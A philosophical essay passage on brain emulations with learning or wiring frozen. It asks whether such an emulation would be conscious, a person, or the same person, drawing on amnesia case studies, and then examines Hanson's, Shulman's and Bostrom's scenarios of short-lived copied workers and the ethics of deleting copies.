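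Evidence from sedated patients is no more decisive, because the drugs also suppress neural activity. For a proper test, researchers would have to block all lasting changes at an awake person's synapses without altering neural activity, then ask what the person was experiencing. Operators could do this with an emulation. If it said that everything looked and felt normal, anyone who trusted its reports when it was learning would have good evidence that it was still conscious. Supporters of IIT, however, would have no reason to believe its reports, whether or not it was learning.

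## Would it be a person?

Suppose an emulation of a retired teacher starts up, gives her name and asks where her husband is. Someone could have two different reasons to doubt that the teacher is back. The emulation might lack something that every person must have, such as reason or self-awareness, or it might be a person, but not the teacher. *Everything and More*, a sceptical paper about brain emulation, also separates these doubts, and points out that emulation could succeed as a way to build artificial intelligence even if it did not preserve anyone's identity.

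Freezing the wiring hardly affects the answer to either question in the first few seconds. The difficulties grow with time, because much of what a person does takes days or years.

### Dennett's six conditions

Philosophers use "person" in two overlapping senses, which Dennett's *Conditions of Personhood* (1976) calls metaphysical and moral. In the metaphysical sense, a person is an intelligent, conscious, feeling agent. In the moral sense, a person is also accountable and has rights and responsibilities. When a court declares a man insane, it stops holding him accountable, but his visitors still talk to him much as they would to anyone else.

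Dennett lists six conditions that he thinks anything must meet to be a person in the moral sense. The last column of the table is an inference about an accurate emulation with learning frozen. An emulation with only its wiring frozen should do at least as well on every row.

| Condition | What it requires | Would a learning-frozen emulation meet it during a run? |
|---|---|---|
| Rationality | Its actions make sense in light of its beliefs and desires | Yes, mostly from old knowledge |
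| Mental states | Others can explain what it does by its beliefs, hopes and fears | Yes |
| The attitude of others | Others treat it as a person | That depends on them |
| Reciprocity | It has beliefs and desires about other people's beliefs and desires | Probably, while it can keep them in mind |
| Language | It means something by its words, and intends listeners to recognise that intention | Yes |
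| Self-consciousness | It can examine its own reasons and try to persuade itself to change | Yes, but the change would not last |

The first three conditions depend on one another, and each of the others builds on those before it. Reciprocity could be an early problem. If a visitor is hiding bad news, the teacher's emulation may believe he hopes not to be asked about her husband. To act on that belief, it has to keep the visitor linked to the secret, which it might fail to do if Fiebig and Lansner are right about working memory.

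Dennett does not think meeting all six conditions would prove that something is a person. He regards personhood as an ideal that humans only approximate, and says any "passing grade" would be arbitrary. A frozen emulation could therefore be closer to the ideal on some tasks, and at some times, than on others.

### Wanting to be different

Harry Frankfurt, whose 1971 paper Dennett draws on for the sixth condition, thought that persons differ from other creatures in having desires about their own desires. For example, a smoker who wants a cigarette may also want their desire to quit to be the one they act on. Frankfurt calls this second want a second-order volition, and he calls a creature without any a "wanton".

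Frankfurt compares two drug addicts. One hates his craving and wishes he did not act on it, while the other does not care which of his desires moves him. According to Pomona College's course notes on the paper, neither has free will, because the first does not have the will he wants and the second has no preference about what his will should be. But only the first is a person in Frankfurt's sense.

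An emulated smoker who had wanted to quit before the scan would still want to, but with learning frozen, it could never lose the craving. Dennett calls second-order desires "an empty notion unless one can act on them", and explains that acting on them means working on yourself as you would on someone else, with arguments, threats and bribes. If an emulation can never change its desires, its second-order desires might seem empty in this sense.

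That would be too harsh, because Frankfurt requires a person to form second-order volitions, not to satisfy them. His unwilling addict is a person even if he never recovers. The emulation could also have some success within a run. For example, reminding itself of how its father died might help it resist the craving for ten minutes.

A learning-frozen emulation could not make steady progress in resolving conflicting desires. *It's Easy Being Free*, a paper on Frankfurt's view, describes a hypothetical woman whose desires conflict but who could reconcile them with enough therapy. The emulation would begin every session as if it were the first. Its operators could edit the craving out of its synapses, but Dennett does not count changes that bypass a person's own reasoning, and compares them to taking a pill.

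### People with amnesia who plan and choose

The best-known account of amnesia as a loss of self is "The Lost Mariner", a chapter of the neurologist Oliver Sacks's 1985 book *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat*. Its subject, Jimmie G., was a former sailor who believed in 1975 that he was 19 and that it was 1945. When Sacks handed him a mirror, he panicked at the sight of his grey hair, but a few minutes later he had forgotten the shock. Sacks wondered whether such a man had been reduced to a "Humean froth", after the philosopher David Hume, who thought the self was only a bundle of passing perceptions.

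*Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) argues against this view. Its main example is K.C., a Canadian who suffered extensive brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1981. He had no episodic memory, the memory of particular events one has lived through, and could not imagine events in his future. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. paused for 15 seconds and said he did not know. He described his state of mind as "blank, I guess".

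But he understood time. He said that he could change the future by acting differently, and that nobody could undo a murder. On a timeline of his life up to the accident, he put 10 of 15 events in the right order, and four of the five he misplaced were events he did not know about. On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, he scored in the lowest 1% on living for present pleasure.

His choices also took the future into account. People normally value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, and *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel* (Kwan, Craver and colleagues, 2011) found that K.C. did too. The tests used rewards of $100 and $2,000 with delays of up to ten years, and his preferences were well within the range of 18 healthy people. If he had lived only in the present, he should have cared far less than they did about distant rewards, and if time had meant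 nothing to him, he should always have picked the larger sum. Three other people with amnesia, D.G., D.A. and H.C., also chose much as healthy people do.

K.C. was also as susceptible as healthy people to the Allais paradox, a common mistake about risk. In the standard version, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. These choices are inconsistent, because the second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. One explanation is that people expect to regret turning down a sure thing and ending up with nothing, yet K.C. could not name a single regret of his own.

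Damage to an area low in the front of the brain does make people short-sighted, in that they discount future rewards steeply. Ciaramelli, De Luca and colleagues studied 12 patients with such damage in *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking* (2021). An accurate emulation would have that area intact, as well as the hippocampus, which K.C. lacked.

The evidence on moral judgement is less consistent. Researchers who worked with K.C. list moral decisions among the abilities he kept. But *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (2016) reports that patients with damage confined to both hippocampi rejected harmful actions of any kind, even when the harm would serve a greater good, and showed more emotional arousal than usual. This difference in judgement is serious if lives are at stake, but it doesn't show that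 the patients had lost their moral sense, since many healthy people also refuse to harm one person to save several.

A patient can make these decisions on the spot, using knowledge from before the injury, but other decisions require learning from the results of earlier ones. In one gambling task, players draw cards from several decks and gradually discover which ones lose money in the long run. Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues, in *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour*, cite findings that amnesic people with hippocampal damage never settle on the good decks, even after many turns. A learning-frozen emulation could probably choose sensibly between $100 today and $200 next year, but it probably wouldn't learn which decks to avoid.

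K.C. could also still change slowly. He had been a thrill-seeker before the accident and was quiet afterwards. When asked, he described himself as quiet, which he must somehow have learned since the accident. If life in a simulated body made a bold person timid, an emulation with frozen wiring would presumably go on calling itself bold.

Researchers still disagree about how amnesia feels. *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients* cites work describing severely amnesic patients as having an altered awareness of past and future. Craver and colleagues would accept that K.C. could not relive the past or picture the future, but they think it is misleading to conclude that he was trapped in the present. Sacks also came to see Jimmie as more than froth. He watched him take Mass with complete absorption and thought he had found a whole man there.

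### Is it still the same person?

If a person is a living human body, then the teacher died when her brain was fixed for scanning, whether or not the emulation's wiring was frozen. The rest of this discussion assumes that a person could in principle survive as an emulation.

In the 1690s, John Locke argued that you are the same person as someone in the past if your consciousness extends back to what that person did. Philosophers usually take him to mean memory. By this criterion the teacher's emulation passes its first test easily, because it remembers her first day at school. But call the teacher on the day of the scan O, her learning-frozen emulation on Monday M, and the same emulation on Tuesday T. M remembers being O, and T remembers being O, but T remembers nothing of being M. Locke's criterion then implies:

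M = O, T = O, but T ≠ M

This is a contradiction, since two things identical to a third must be identical to each other. Thomas Reid made a similar objection in 1785. He described a general who remembers capturing a flag as a young officer but has forgotten a childhood flogging that the officer remembered. If only its wiring were frozen, the emulation would avoid the contradiction for as long as it remembered the days since the scan.

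Recall alone may not be enough for Locke's criterion. Klein and Nichols (2012) describe a patient who had autobiographical memories but no sense that they belonged to him. An emulation could likewise recite the teacher's past accurately but feel that it was someone else's, so its builders would have to ask how the memories felt as well as check that they were correct.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit avoided Reid's problem by defining psychological continuity as an overlapping chain of strong connections. Direct connections include memories and the persistence of beliefs, desires and character traits. A person is strongly connected to someone the day before if there are at least half as many direct connections between them as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. The general is therefore continuous with the boy even if he remembers nothing of the boy's life.

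As a rough example with invented numbers, suppose the teacher has 10,000 memories, beliefs, desires and habits, and loses 10 of them and gains 10 new ones each day. She keeps 9,990 overnight, so her connection to herself the day before is very strong. After 1,000 days she might have none of the original 10,000, but the chain of connections would be unbroken. Her learning-frozen emulation would still have all 10,000 after 1,000 days, because it would not lose or gain any. By this count, it would be more closely connected to the teacher as she was on the day of the scan than she herself would have been by then.

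All 10,000 of those connections, however, began before the scan. A learning-frozen emulation could use working memory to connect one minute of Monday to the next, but by Tuesday it would remember nothing from Monday. It would still be connected to the teacher's past, but it would form no new lasting connections. A wiring-frozen emulation would keep forming them, though perhaps fewer or weaker ones as the months passed, and it might overwrite old memories to make room. After several years, it could have more memories of its own than a learning-frozen emulation and fewer of the teacher's.

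Parfit also argued that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, not identity itself. If he was right, the teacher would have had good reason to care what happened to either emulation. She might still feel cheated by the one that could not learn, as someone might feel about a holiday they were certain to forget.

### Does a person need a story?

Marya Schechtman treated the growth of the chain as more important. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), she argued that people become persons by understanding their lives as unfolding stories. The story can stay in the background, but they must be able to explain parts of it when asked, and it must agree with basic facts about the world.

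A frozen emulation would begin with a detailed life story that ended at the scan. It could explain why the teacher left her first school, but it could not add later events, so the story would come to conflict with the facts. Five years on, it would still expect its grandchildren to be small. W.O. has the same problem each morning until he reads his notes. Notes might also update an emulation's story, but only for as long as it kept them in mind.

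It is unclear how badly amnesia damages storytelling. Craver and colleagues mention that some patients, including K.C., have profound difficulty retelling stories they know. *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia* points out that such patients could do badly either because they cannot come up with details or because they cannot tie the details together. It concludes that they can still build a narrative. An emulation's hippocampus would be intact, so it should be able to tell the story of its life up to the scan as well as the teacher could.

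Galen Strawson rejected the idea that everyone lives this way, or ought to. In "Against Narrativity" (2004), he described himself as episodic, meaning that he knows he has a past but has little sense that his present self was there for it. He thought that episodic people could live well and morally. He cited the third Earl of Shaftesbury, who wrote that he would not mind losing his self every hour and being twenty selves in succession, so long as he kept his outlook on life. An emulation with frozen learning would come very close to the life Shaftesbury described.

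Strawson gives a good reason to doubt that a person needs a story, but he does not show that a person can do without change. He also thought that the past shapes us without our remembering it, as years of practice shape a musician's playing. Episodic people keep learning in this way, but an emulation with its learning frozen would not.

Relatives of patients seem to link identity more to moral character than to memory. In 2015 Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols published a survey of people whose family members had frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or ALS, a disease that mainly impairs movement. Relatives reported the greatest loss of identity in frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour. Changes in moral character predicted these judgements far better than memory loss did.

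On this evidence, the teacher's family would probably accept a frozen emulation as her if it was as kind and honest as ever. With learning frozen, its long-term character would not change. But the survey measures how the patients seemed to their relatives, who could remember the whole relationship for them. It cannot establish whether a person has survived, because a convincing impostor could also seem like the same person to relatives.

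### Changing one's mind and forming a character

Suppose the teacher fell out with her brother over money long before the scan. One morning, a visitor shows her emulation a bank record proving that he had told the truth. The emulation understands the record and admits that it was unfair to him. If its learning is frozen, it will be angry with him again by the afternoon. The visitor could show it the record every day for a year and get the same admission each time.

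Responding to reasons at the time seems to be enough for personhood, though a person needs lasting change to live well. Dennett's account of responsibility gives some reason to think that lasting change matters to personhood too. Persons can argue one another into and out of things, and we usually argue with people to affect what they do later. If no argument ever has a later effect, talking to the emulation could come to seem like pressing a button that produces an apology. Unlike a button, however, the emulation would respond to the content of the record, rejecting a forgery and asking about a suspicious date. A man who forgives his brother an hour before dying has also changed his mind, even though he has no time left to act on it.

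Character takes longer to form than an opinion. Aristotle thought people become brave by repeatedly doing brave things. A newborn with frozen synapses could never begin that process, so it would probably never become a person. The teacher, however, had formed most of her character decades before the scan, and her emulation would inherit it.

Someone might answer that a person is always partly unfinished. We admire a friend's loyalty partly because it could have lapsed, and the emulation's loyalty could lapse for only a few minutes at a time. I do not think this excludes it from personhood, because it would still feel temptation and have to resist it each time, although it would never get better at resisting. An emulation with only its wiring frozen might at least form new habits over days or weeks, but nobody knows whether it could become noticeably braver or more patient over several years.

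### Keeping a promise

Glannon, in *The Neuroethics of Memory*, holds that moral agency requires both working memory and prospective memory, which is remembering to do what you intended. If the emulation promises at nine o'clock to ring a friend at noon, it needs some way to remember the promise until then.

Notes and alarms could do that, as they did for J.C. For example, an alarm rings at noon, the emulation reads that it promised to phone, and it phones because it thinks people should keep their word. It acts for its own reason, even though the reminder came from a screen. *Everything and More* describes the view that objects such as a phone can be part of someone's mind, although it addresses a different question. If that view is right, the emulation remembered its promise. Even if the view is wrong, the emulation kept its promise the way busy people often do.

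Nietzsche gave perhaps the best reason to think that promising is essential to being a person. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he treated the ability to make promises as the great achievement that separates humans from animals, because it lets people answer for their future actions. An emulation that could not learn would need help to do this. If it understood its condition, it could not honestly promise to remember something later, but it could promise to set an alarm as a reminder.

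A patient who cannot keep a promise made that morning can still be wronged when we break a promise to them. This is a good reason to distinguish being a person who can take on commitments from being a person who can be wronged. An emulation that could not keep its word would be a poor party to a contract, but we could still wrong it by lying to it. A wiring-frozen emulation could probably keep a promise about tomorrow without any help, but a promise to look after someone for the next 20 years would be much riskier.

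### Answering for a past act

Dennett, following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, says that people are responsible for an intentional act only if they were aware of it, because only then can they say what they were doing and why. If the emulation insulted a nurse at nine, it could have explained the insult then, but if she complained at four, it would know no more about it than anyone else who had heard about it, because its learning is frozen.

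Locke would probably not have punished the emulation for an act it could no longer remember. He thought that, in perfect justice, nobody should answer for what they cannot be conscious of having done. He accepted that courts punish people for what they did while drunk, but only because a court cannot tell whether they have really forgotten. The emulation also could not learn anything from being punished.

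But the emulation would still have the same character that produced the insult. If it heard a recording, it could probably explain the insult better than anyone else, and it could apologise sincerely. K.C. said that people who regret something might "try to make it right", so even someone with no memory of his own actions can understand what an apology is for. The nurse would be entitled to an apology. I would call the emulation responsible at nine, but I think it would be unfair to punish it at four.

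Whoever froze it should also take some of the blame. A drunk driver who remembers nothing is still at fault for drinking, and the teacher might be similarly responsible if she had agreed to the freeze. If her operators had imposed it, they would be more like someone who had spiked her drink. An emulation with only its wiring frozen would probably remember the insult at four, so it could not use memory loss as an excuse.

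### Deepening a relationship

*Memory as Social Glue*, a study of close relationships in people with amnesia, describes K.C. as friendly and cooperative. He interacted well with others but seldom started a conversation. His good manners evidently did not depend on forming new memories of the people he met.

Staniloiu and Markowitsch mention that the man who went on introducing his wife as his fiancée also helped her when they climbed a mountain, because he knew from before his accident that she found it difficult. An emulation could look after an old friend in the same way, using what it knew about her at the time of the scan. It would not learn that her bad knee had since healed, or that she had come to hate being helped.

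One could argue that persons exist only among other persons, and Dennett's third condition comes close to this view. If the emulation could never get to know anyone new, people might eventually stop treating it as one of them, but they could still treat it as a person during a conversation. Two strangers who talk on a train and never meet again treat each other as persons for the whole journey, which requires only that each take the other seriously at the time.

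A friendship also requires the ability to learn. If its learning were frozen, the emulation would greet someone it met after the scan as a stranger every time, even if she visited every afternoon for ten years. She could tell it about her divorce repeatedly, and it would never ask on a later visit how she was coping. If only its wiring were frozen, it could still learn and would probably ask the next day.

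## Could frozen emulations serve as copied workers, and what would ending a copy mean?

Much paid work, unlike friendship, does not require lasting memory. Someone who answers customers' calls can forget each caller soon after hanging up. Several writers on emulation have therefore imagined workers who run for a few hours, finish a job and stop for good. Freezing might make such workers cheaper or more predictable, if they could still do the job. It might also change what they lose when somebody switches them off.

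### Short-lived workers in *The Age of Em*

Economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a possible economy run by emulations, or "ems". Hanson assumes that an employer can train one emulation for a job and then copy it as often as there is work. In his scenario, competition pushes wages down to about the cost of renting the hardware. Most of the work falls to "spurs", copies that start when a workday begins and end or retire by its close. Many of their tasks take about an hour.

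Those are hours as the spur experiences them. A typical em would run about 1,000 times as fast as a human brain, so an eight-hour shift would take 29 seconds of ordinary time.

Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but the employer loses whatever the copy learns from the task. Spurs can also keep secrets. A police spur could read someone's private files and report only evidence of a crime, and its memory of everything else would be lost when it was ended.

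Some ems work for much longer. In Klein's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson puts their useful careers at perhaps a century of subjective time, while the figure on his book's website is a few centuries. He thinks minds grow inflexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, until younger ems outcompete them. The old ones then retire and run at a slower speed, which costs very little.

### Saved states and resets

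Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, had already described how an employer might exploit saved copies. People work far better at some times than at others, because they get tired, bored or distracted. Shulman suggests saving an emulation's state regularly, finding the moment when it worked best, and starting a copy from that moment for each short task. The employer deletes the copy when the task ends. If a job takes longer than the peak lasts, one copy can learn what the job requires. The employer then saves that copy and gives each part of the job to a new copy of it. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

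Shulman also discusses loyalty. An employer could test one saved state exhaustively, and every copy would start with the loyalties found in testing. Experience might change those loyalties, so the copies would consent to deletion after a limited time. Shulman calls a group of related emulations that accept such sacrifices a superorganism. He imagines rival countries enforcing a weapons treaty with joint teams of copies. The inspectors would regularly return to a saved state, so neither country would have to fear that the inspectors might use its secrets against it.

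Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a possible future in which a typical copy wakes rested and eager, with memories of years of training, a holiday and a rousing speech. It would work for a day without worrying much about its own end, and its owner would then replace it with a fresh copy, which might be cheaper than letting it sleep. Bostrom says it would be hard to write a book this way, but thinks a trained shop assistant might need to remember new information for only twenty minutes. Other workers would keep their memories and continue learning for years, and the best would become templates for millions of copies a day.

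### Forgetting after the shift or during it

Neither Shulman nor Bostrom considers switching off plasticity in these workers, and Hanson's chapter summaries do not mention it. In their scenarios, copies learn normally while they run, and then the employer discards what they learned. A worker without plasticity would not retain what it learned even during the shift.

Suppose a caller at 9:05 describes an unusual printer fault, and the copy that takes the call spends half an hour finding the cause. At 11:00 someone else calls with the same fault. An ordinary spur, which its employer will delete at five, remembers the answer and solves the problem in a minute. A copy whose learning is frozen has to find the cause again for this caller and for every later one with that fault.

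Freezing only the wiring would hardly affect a spur, which could probably still remember the morning's calls at the end of its shift. The employer might save some programming effort and notice no difference, but freezing learning as well would change the worker.

Freezing learning would also make resets nearly pointless as a way of removing memories. Resetting an ordinary spur after an eight-hour workday erases its memory of the day, whereas a copy with frozen learning would already have forgotten everything except the last few moments and anything it was rehearsing.

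### What an employer would gain by freezing

Copies that could not learn would stay alike, so an employer could find out a lot about all of them by testing one. The gain may be small for short shifts, since few people's characters change much in a workday. It would be larger if copies ran for months, but frozen copies would not get better at their jobs in that time, so the employer could get much the same result by resetting copies that can learn.

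Freezing learning would only partly protect a guard's loyalty. The guard could not build up a grievance over several weeks, but it could still change its mind for a few minutes, long enough for a thief to talk it into opening a door. Similar copies also share weaknesses, so a story that fooled one guard would probably fool the others. None of them would learn from the experience, whereas an ordinary spur might be suspicious an hour after being tricked.

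Freezing might also prevent mental ageing, if Hanson is right that minds become inflexible by adapting. But a worker that can't learn anything is already less flexible than the oldest of Hanson's retired emulations. Employers could instead keep their workforce young by making new copies from the same saved state, which does not age in storage.

Freezing learning could save storage in a way that resets could not. Most of an emulation's data would describe its synapses, and each ordinary copy needs its own set because the strengths change as it learns. Learning-frozen copies could in principle share a single set, since none of them would alter it. The saving would depend on the hardware, and would be small on a chip that stored each synapse's strength next to the circuit that used it.

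### Which jobs it could do

The table sorts some jobs by how long the worker has to remember new information. All the entries are inferences, and they assume an accurate emulation that already has the necessary training.

| Job | How long new information must last | Learning-frozen worker | Wiring-frozen worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking photographs of parcels for damage | Seconds | Probably able | Able |
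| Serving a customer in a shop | About 20 minutes | Able only with notes in view | Probably able |
| Auditing a small company's accounts in a day | Hours | Unable | Probably able |
| Teaching a class for a term | Months | Unable | Doubtful |
| Running a research group | Years | Unable | Very doubtful |

An ordinary spur could do the first three jobs, but the last two need a worker who keeps its memories from one day to the next.

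Even a seemingly simple job like that of Bostrom's shop assistant can be demanding, because it may require remembering something for twenty minutes, far longer than working memory lasts without rehearsal. If a customer mentions at the start that her son is allergic to nuts and then asks about six kinds of biscuit, an assistant with frozen wiring might have forgotten the allergy by the fourth and recommend a biscuit that contains nuts. A note reading "nut allergy" would prevent the mistake.

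Hanson suggests using spurs for auditing, among other things, because they cannot leak what they have read. A learning-frozen auditor would be even more discreet, but it would be bad at the job. It could spot a wrong total on one page, but fraud often shows up only when someone compares an invoice on page 3 with a payment on page 90. Shulman's treaty inspectors would have the same problem if frozen. They need to remember a suspicious delivery until they have seen the warehouse, and forget it only after they have reported it.

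### What an hour of work would cost

A simple formula helps to show when short-lived copies pay:

cost per useful hour = (rL + K/N) / (L − b)

Here r is the cost of running a copy for an hour, L is the length of the run in hours, and b is the time it spends on its briefing before it can start. K is the cost of training the template, which the employer spreads over N copies. Suppose r = 1, b = 0.5, K = 1,000 and N = 10,000. These numbers are invented. Each copy then carries 0.1 of the training cost, and the results are:

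- two-hour run: (2 + 0.1) / 1.5 = 1.40
- eight-hour run: (8 + 0.1) / 7.5 = 1.08

The two-hour copy is more expensive because it spends a quarter of its time being briefed. With the same briefing, a one-hour copy would cost 2.20 per useful hour, so the hour-long tasks that Hanson describes make sense only if the briefing is very short. With a three-minute briefing, the cost falls to about 1.16.

If a permanent worker works 12 hours a day, five days a week, and its employer pays to run it all the time, 168 hours of running produce 60 hours of work each week. That is 2.80 hours of running per hour of work, or 2.6 times the cost of the eight-hour copy, which is within Hanson's range. The permanent worker would have to be 2.6 times as productive to make up the difference, as it might be in a job that rewards long experience.

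Specialised work is also less suited to short runs. If the employer needs only 100 copies, each copy's share of the training cost is 10 units. An eight-hour copy then costs 2.40 units per useful hour, and a two-hour copy costs 8.00. Disposable workers would therefore be most attractive for jobs that thousands of copies can do in the same way.

The formula assumes that a copy remembers its briefing for the whole run, but a copy that cannot learn would forget it. It could instead work from a 50-word instruction on the wall. Reading this every two minutes, at 250 words a minute, would take 12 seconds each time, or a tenth of the copy's time. An eight-hour run would then contain 7.2 useful hours, at a cost of about 1.13 each.

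That looks close to the ordinary copy's 1.08, but the ordinary copy would also improve with practice. If its output rose steadily by a fifth during the shift, its average output would be 10% above its starting level, and each unit of work would cost about 0.98. A frozen copy would match that only if freezing cut the hourly running cost by about 13%. Freezing might save that much if copies could share their synapse data, but nobody knows whether it would.

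Employers could avoid briefing every copy by using Shulman's method. They would let one copy learn the job for half an hour, save it, and make frozen workers from the saved version. This works when every copy needs the same information, but not for details that differ between copies, such as a customer's name. The method would work just as well for ordinary spurs.

### Doubts about the scenario

In a 2016 review for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan complains that Hanson's book predicts how ems would behave from how people behave, even though Hanson expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan thinks employers would pick the most robot-like people they could find, such as humble workaholics with little personal life. If he is right, ordinary human behaviour is a poor guide to how ems would live or feel about ending.

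Caplan also rejects Hanson's estimate that the em economy could double every month. The estimate is based partly on the claim that a 3D printer might be able to make all its own parts within weeks. Caplan replies that growth depends on hundreds of slower things, including planning rules and natural resources. There would still be a case for using spurs if growth were slower, but there might not be as many copies as in Hanson's scenario.

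A reader of the review asked why anyone would leave an em running once it had finished its task. Hanson replied in the Econlib comments that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. That is a reason to keep some workers longer, and a stronger reason not to freeze them. In the blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson makes a related objection to running a whole workforce as brief copies of one version. Copies that adapt to different tasks get better at them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into a single mind. Copies with frozen learning would never adapt.

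Hanson expected other kinds of artificial intelligence to be less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrived, and this now looks like his weakest assumption. AI has advanced rapidly since 2016, while nobody has emulated even a mouse brain. If ordinary software can answer the phone more cheaply, no employer will need a frozen emulation to do it. Bostrom expected the period of emulated workers to be brief in any case, because millions of emulated researchers would soon develop something better.

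Regulation could also prevent emulations from being used as copied workers. Hanson generally assumes competitive markets with few rules, but he accepts that strong global coordination could restrict copying. He thinks this would require intrusive surveillance. Whether governments should restrict copying depends partly on what happens to a copy when it ends.

### Is the end of a copy a death?

Hanson expects ems to see a spur that ends as "a part of them they choose not to remember". Shulman repeats Hanson's 1994 suggestion that, for an emulation, being deleted by its employer and replaced with a copy saved the night before may be no worse than waking up after a night out with no memory of it.

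The comparison with the drinker works best when copies run one after another. Suppose an emulated accountant called Ruth is saved at eight on Monday morning. One copy works until five that day and is then ended, and another starts from the same saved state on Tuesday. Tuesday's Ruth shares a past with Monday's but has no memory of Monday, much as the drinker has no memory of the night before. However, the drinker still has a headache, and perhaps a new habit or dislike she cannot explain, while Tuesday's Ruth keeps nothing from Monday.

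It works less well when the original carries on. If Ruth spends Monday at home while her spur does the accounts, the spur is more like a twin who shared her past until that morning than an earlier stage of her life. Shulman cites a 2009 survey about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Over a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. But, as he points out, the question was about someone's future self, not a second copy running at the same time.

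If each copy is a separate person, then every spur dies, and running 10,000 two-hour copies means 10,000 deaths for 20,000 hours of running time. *Superintelligence 18*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's chapter, accepts that turning off a copy is in a sense killing a person. Resetting a copy is no better on this view, because it ends one copy and starts another. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a work of fiction about an uploaded mind, likewise treats returning a copy to its initial state as much the same as deleting it.

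Employers who took this view seriously could keep the copies instead of deleting them. Hanson thinks ems could afford to store a complete backup every five subjective minutes, so storing each spur's final state should be affordable too. A stored copy could in principle be restarted, though one that nobody ever restarts is hardly better off than a deleted one. Employers could also retire copies by running them slowly. Running costs are roughly proportional to speed, so a copy at a thousandth of human speed would cost about a thousandth as much per day, but it would experience only 86 seconds in that time.

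On a third view, the loss is a matter of degree. A copy that has run for an afternoon is nearly identical to its saved state, so deleting it is like losing the afternoon. After ten years it has friends, plans and opinions that exist nowhere else, and deleting it is close to an ordinary death. This seems more reasonable than counting every deletion as a death, or counting none, but it leaves the boundary unclear. Hanson says we do not know whether identity fades gradually or in steps as copies grow apart.

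The view that the loss is a matter of degree also has trouble with large numbers of copies. If a copy gains ten lasting memories in a day, deleting 1,000 one-day copies destroys 10,000 memories, the total that the emulated teacher example assumed for a whole person. Most of those memories might be near duplicates if the copies all worked the same dull shift. But if each copy had spent the day with a different dying patient, it would be harder to say that almost nothing was lost.

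What ending a copy means would also matter in war. Shulman describes a war in which the aggressor's first strike would succeed but retaliation would destroy 90% of the aggressor's population. People who each wanted to live would call that a disaster, but a superorganism that deletes and replaces its members every day might consider it normal.

### Does freezing lessen the loss?

On the view that the loss in ending a copy depends on how far it has diverged from its saved state, a frozen copy would be the ideal disposable worker. Even after ten years it would barely differ from that state, so its employer could delete it and lose almost nothing.

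A frozen copy's lack of new memories does not show that ending it is harmless. Suppose two copies of Ruth each work from nine to five, one as an ordinary spur and the other with learning frozen. The spur loses eight hours of memories when it ends. The frozen copy has lost the same eight hours by then, a few moments at a time. Little is left to destroy at five o'clock because the employer prevented the copy from accumulating memories, so the employer cannot use their absence as an excuse for ending it.

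Freezing removes part of the loss in ending a copy. During the day, an ordinary spur may have grown fond of a colleague or thought of a better way to do the accounts, and these are lost when it ends. The frozen copy would leave nothing from that day unfinished. It would still want what Ruth wanted before the scan, such as seeing her sister again, but if the original Ruth is still running, she can visit the sister.

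If death is bad mainly because it takes away a future worth living, the harm of deleting a frozen copy depends mainly on what it could have gone on to experience. The operators could switch its learning back on, and it would then have as much of a future as any other copy. Deleting it takes that future away, however little the copy has changed since the scan. Freezing therefore reduces the loss of what the copy had become, but mostly just makes the loss of its future harder to see.

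### Agreeing to it before copying

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that an emulation can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. The terms might include the copy's starting resources and a condition that it ends when it can no longer pay for itself. He thinks ordinary contracts of this kind would achieve most of what Shulman expects from loyalty.

Such consent is unusually strong in one respect, because the copy, unlike anyone alive today, would remember agreeing to its own creation, for reasons that it still held a moment later. It is weaker in another, because the person who agrees may not expect to bear the consequences. If Ruth thinks of herself as the one who will stay at home, she may accept terms for the spur that she would never accept for herself.

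A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* points out that people who care only about themselves, and do not identify with their copies, would consent with almost no assurances about how the copies would be treated. Each copy would be just as selfish, and would find itself bound by the bad terms. An employer looking for willing signers would find these people first. Consent therefore counts for more when it comes from someone who expects to care about the copy.

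Hanson describes a sealed "safe" into which two ems each put a spur. The spurs can discuss secrets inside, and only a single yes or no comes out. Ruth could adapt this by sending one copy through a complete shift, having it asked just before the end whether it would agree again, and letting out only the answer. A no would give her a good reason to refuse the contract.

Consent usually also includes the right to withdraw, as it does for volunteers in a medical trial. An ordinary spur could change its mind partway through a job and say so. A learning-frozen copy could too, but it would soon forget that it had refused, and an unscrupulous employer could wait a few minutes and ask again. A fair employer would have to record the first refusal and act on it. Because the copies are so alike, that refusal would also be evidence of what the others would say in the same position.

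"Lena" (2021), a short story by the writer qntm, imagines what happens when nobody can withdraw. It is written as an encyclopedia article about the first usable brain scan, whose copies people all over the world put to work. The man who was scanned comes to regret it and wants every copy deleted, but by then he has no control over them. The operators have learned that the copies cooperate best when told a false date. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence about real emulations, but a worker whose learning is frozen would be particularly easy to lie to, since it could not remember enough to catch the operators contradicting themselves.

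### Suffering that nobody remembers

Deleting a copy also removes a witness to what happened to it. Suppose a fault in the simulated body causes severe pain for one minute in each of 10,000 copies. That adds up to almost a week of pain, and after the copies end, nobody remembers it.

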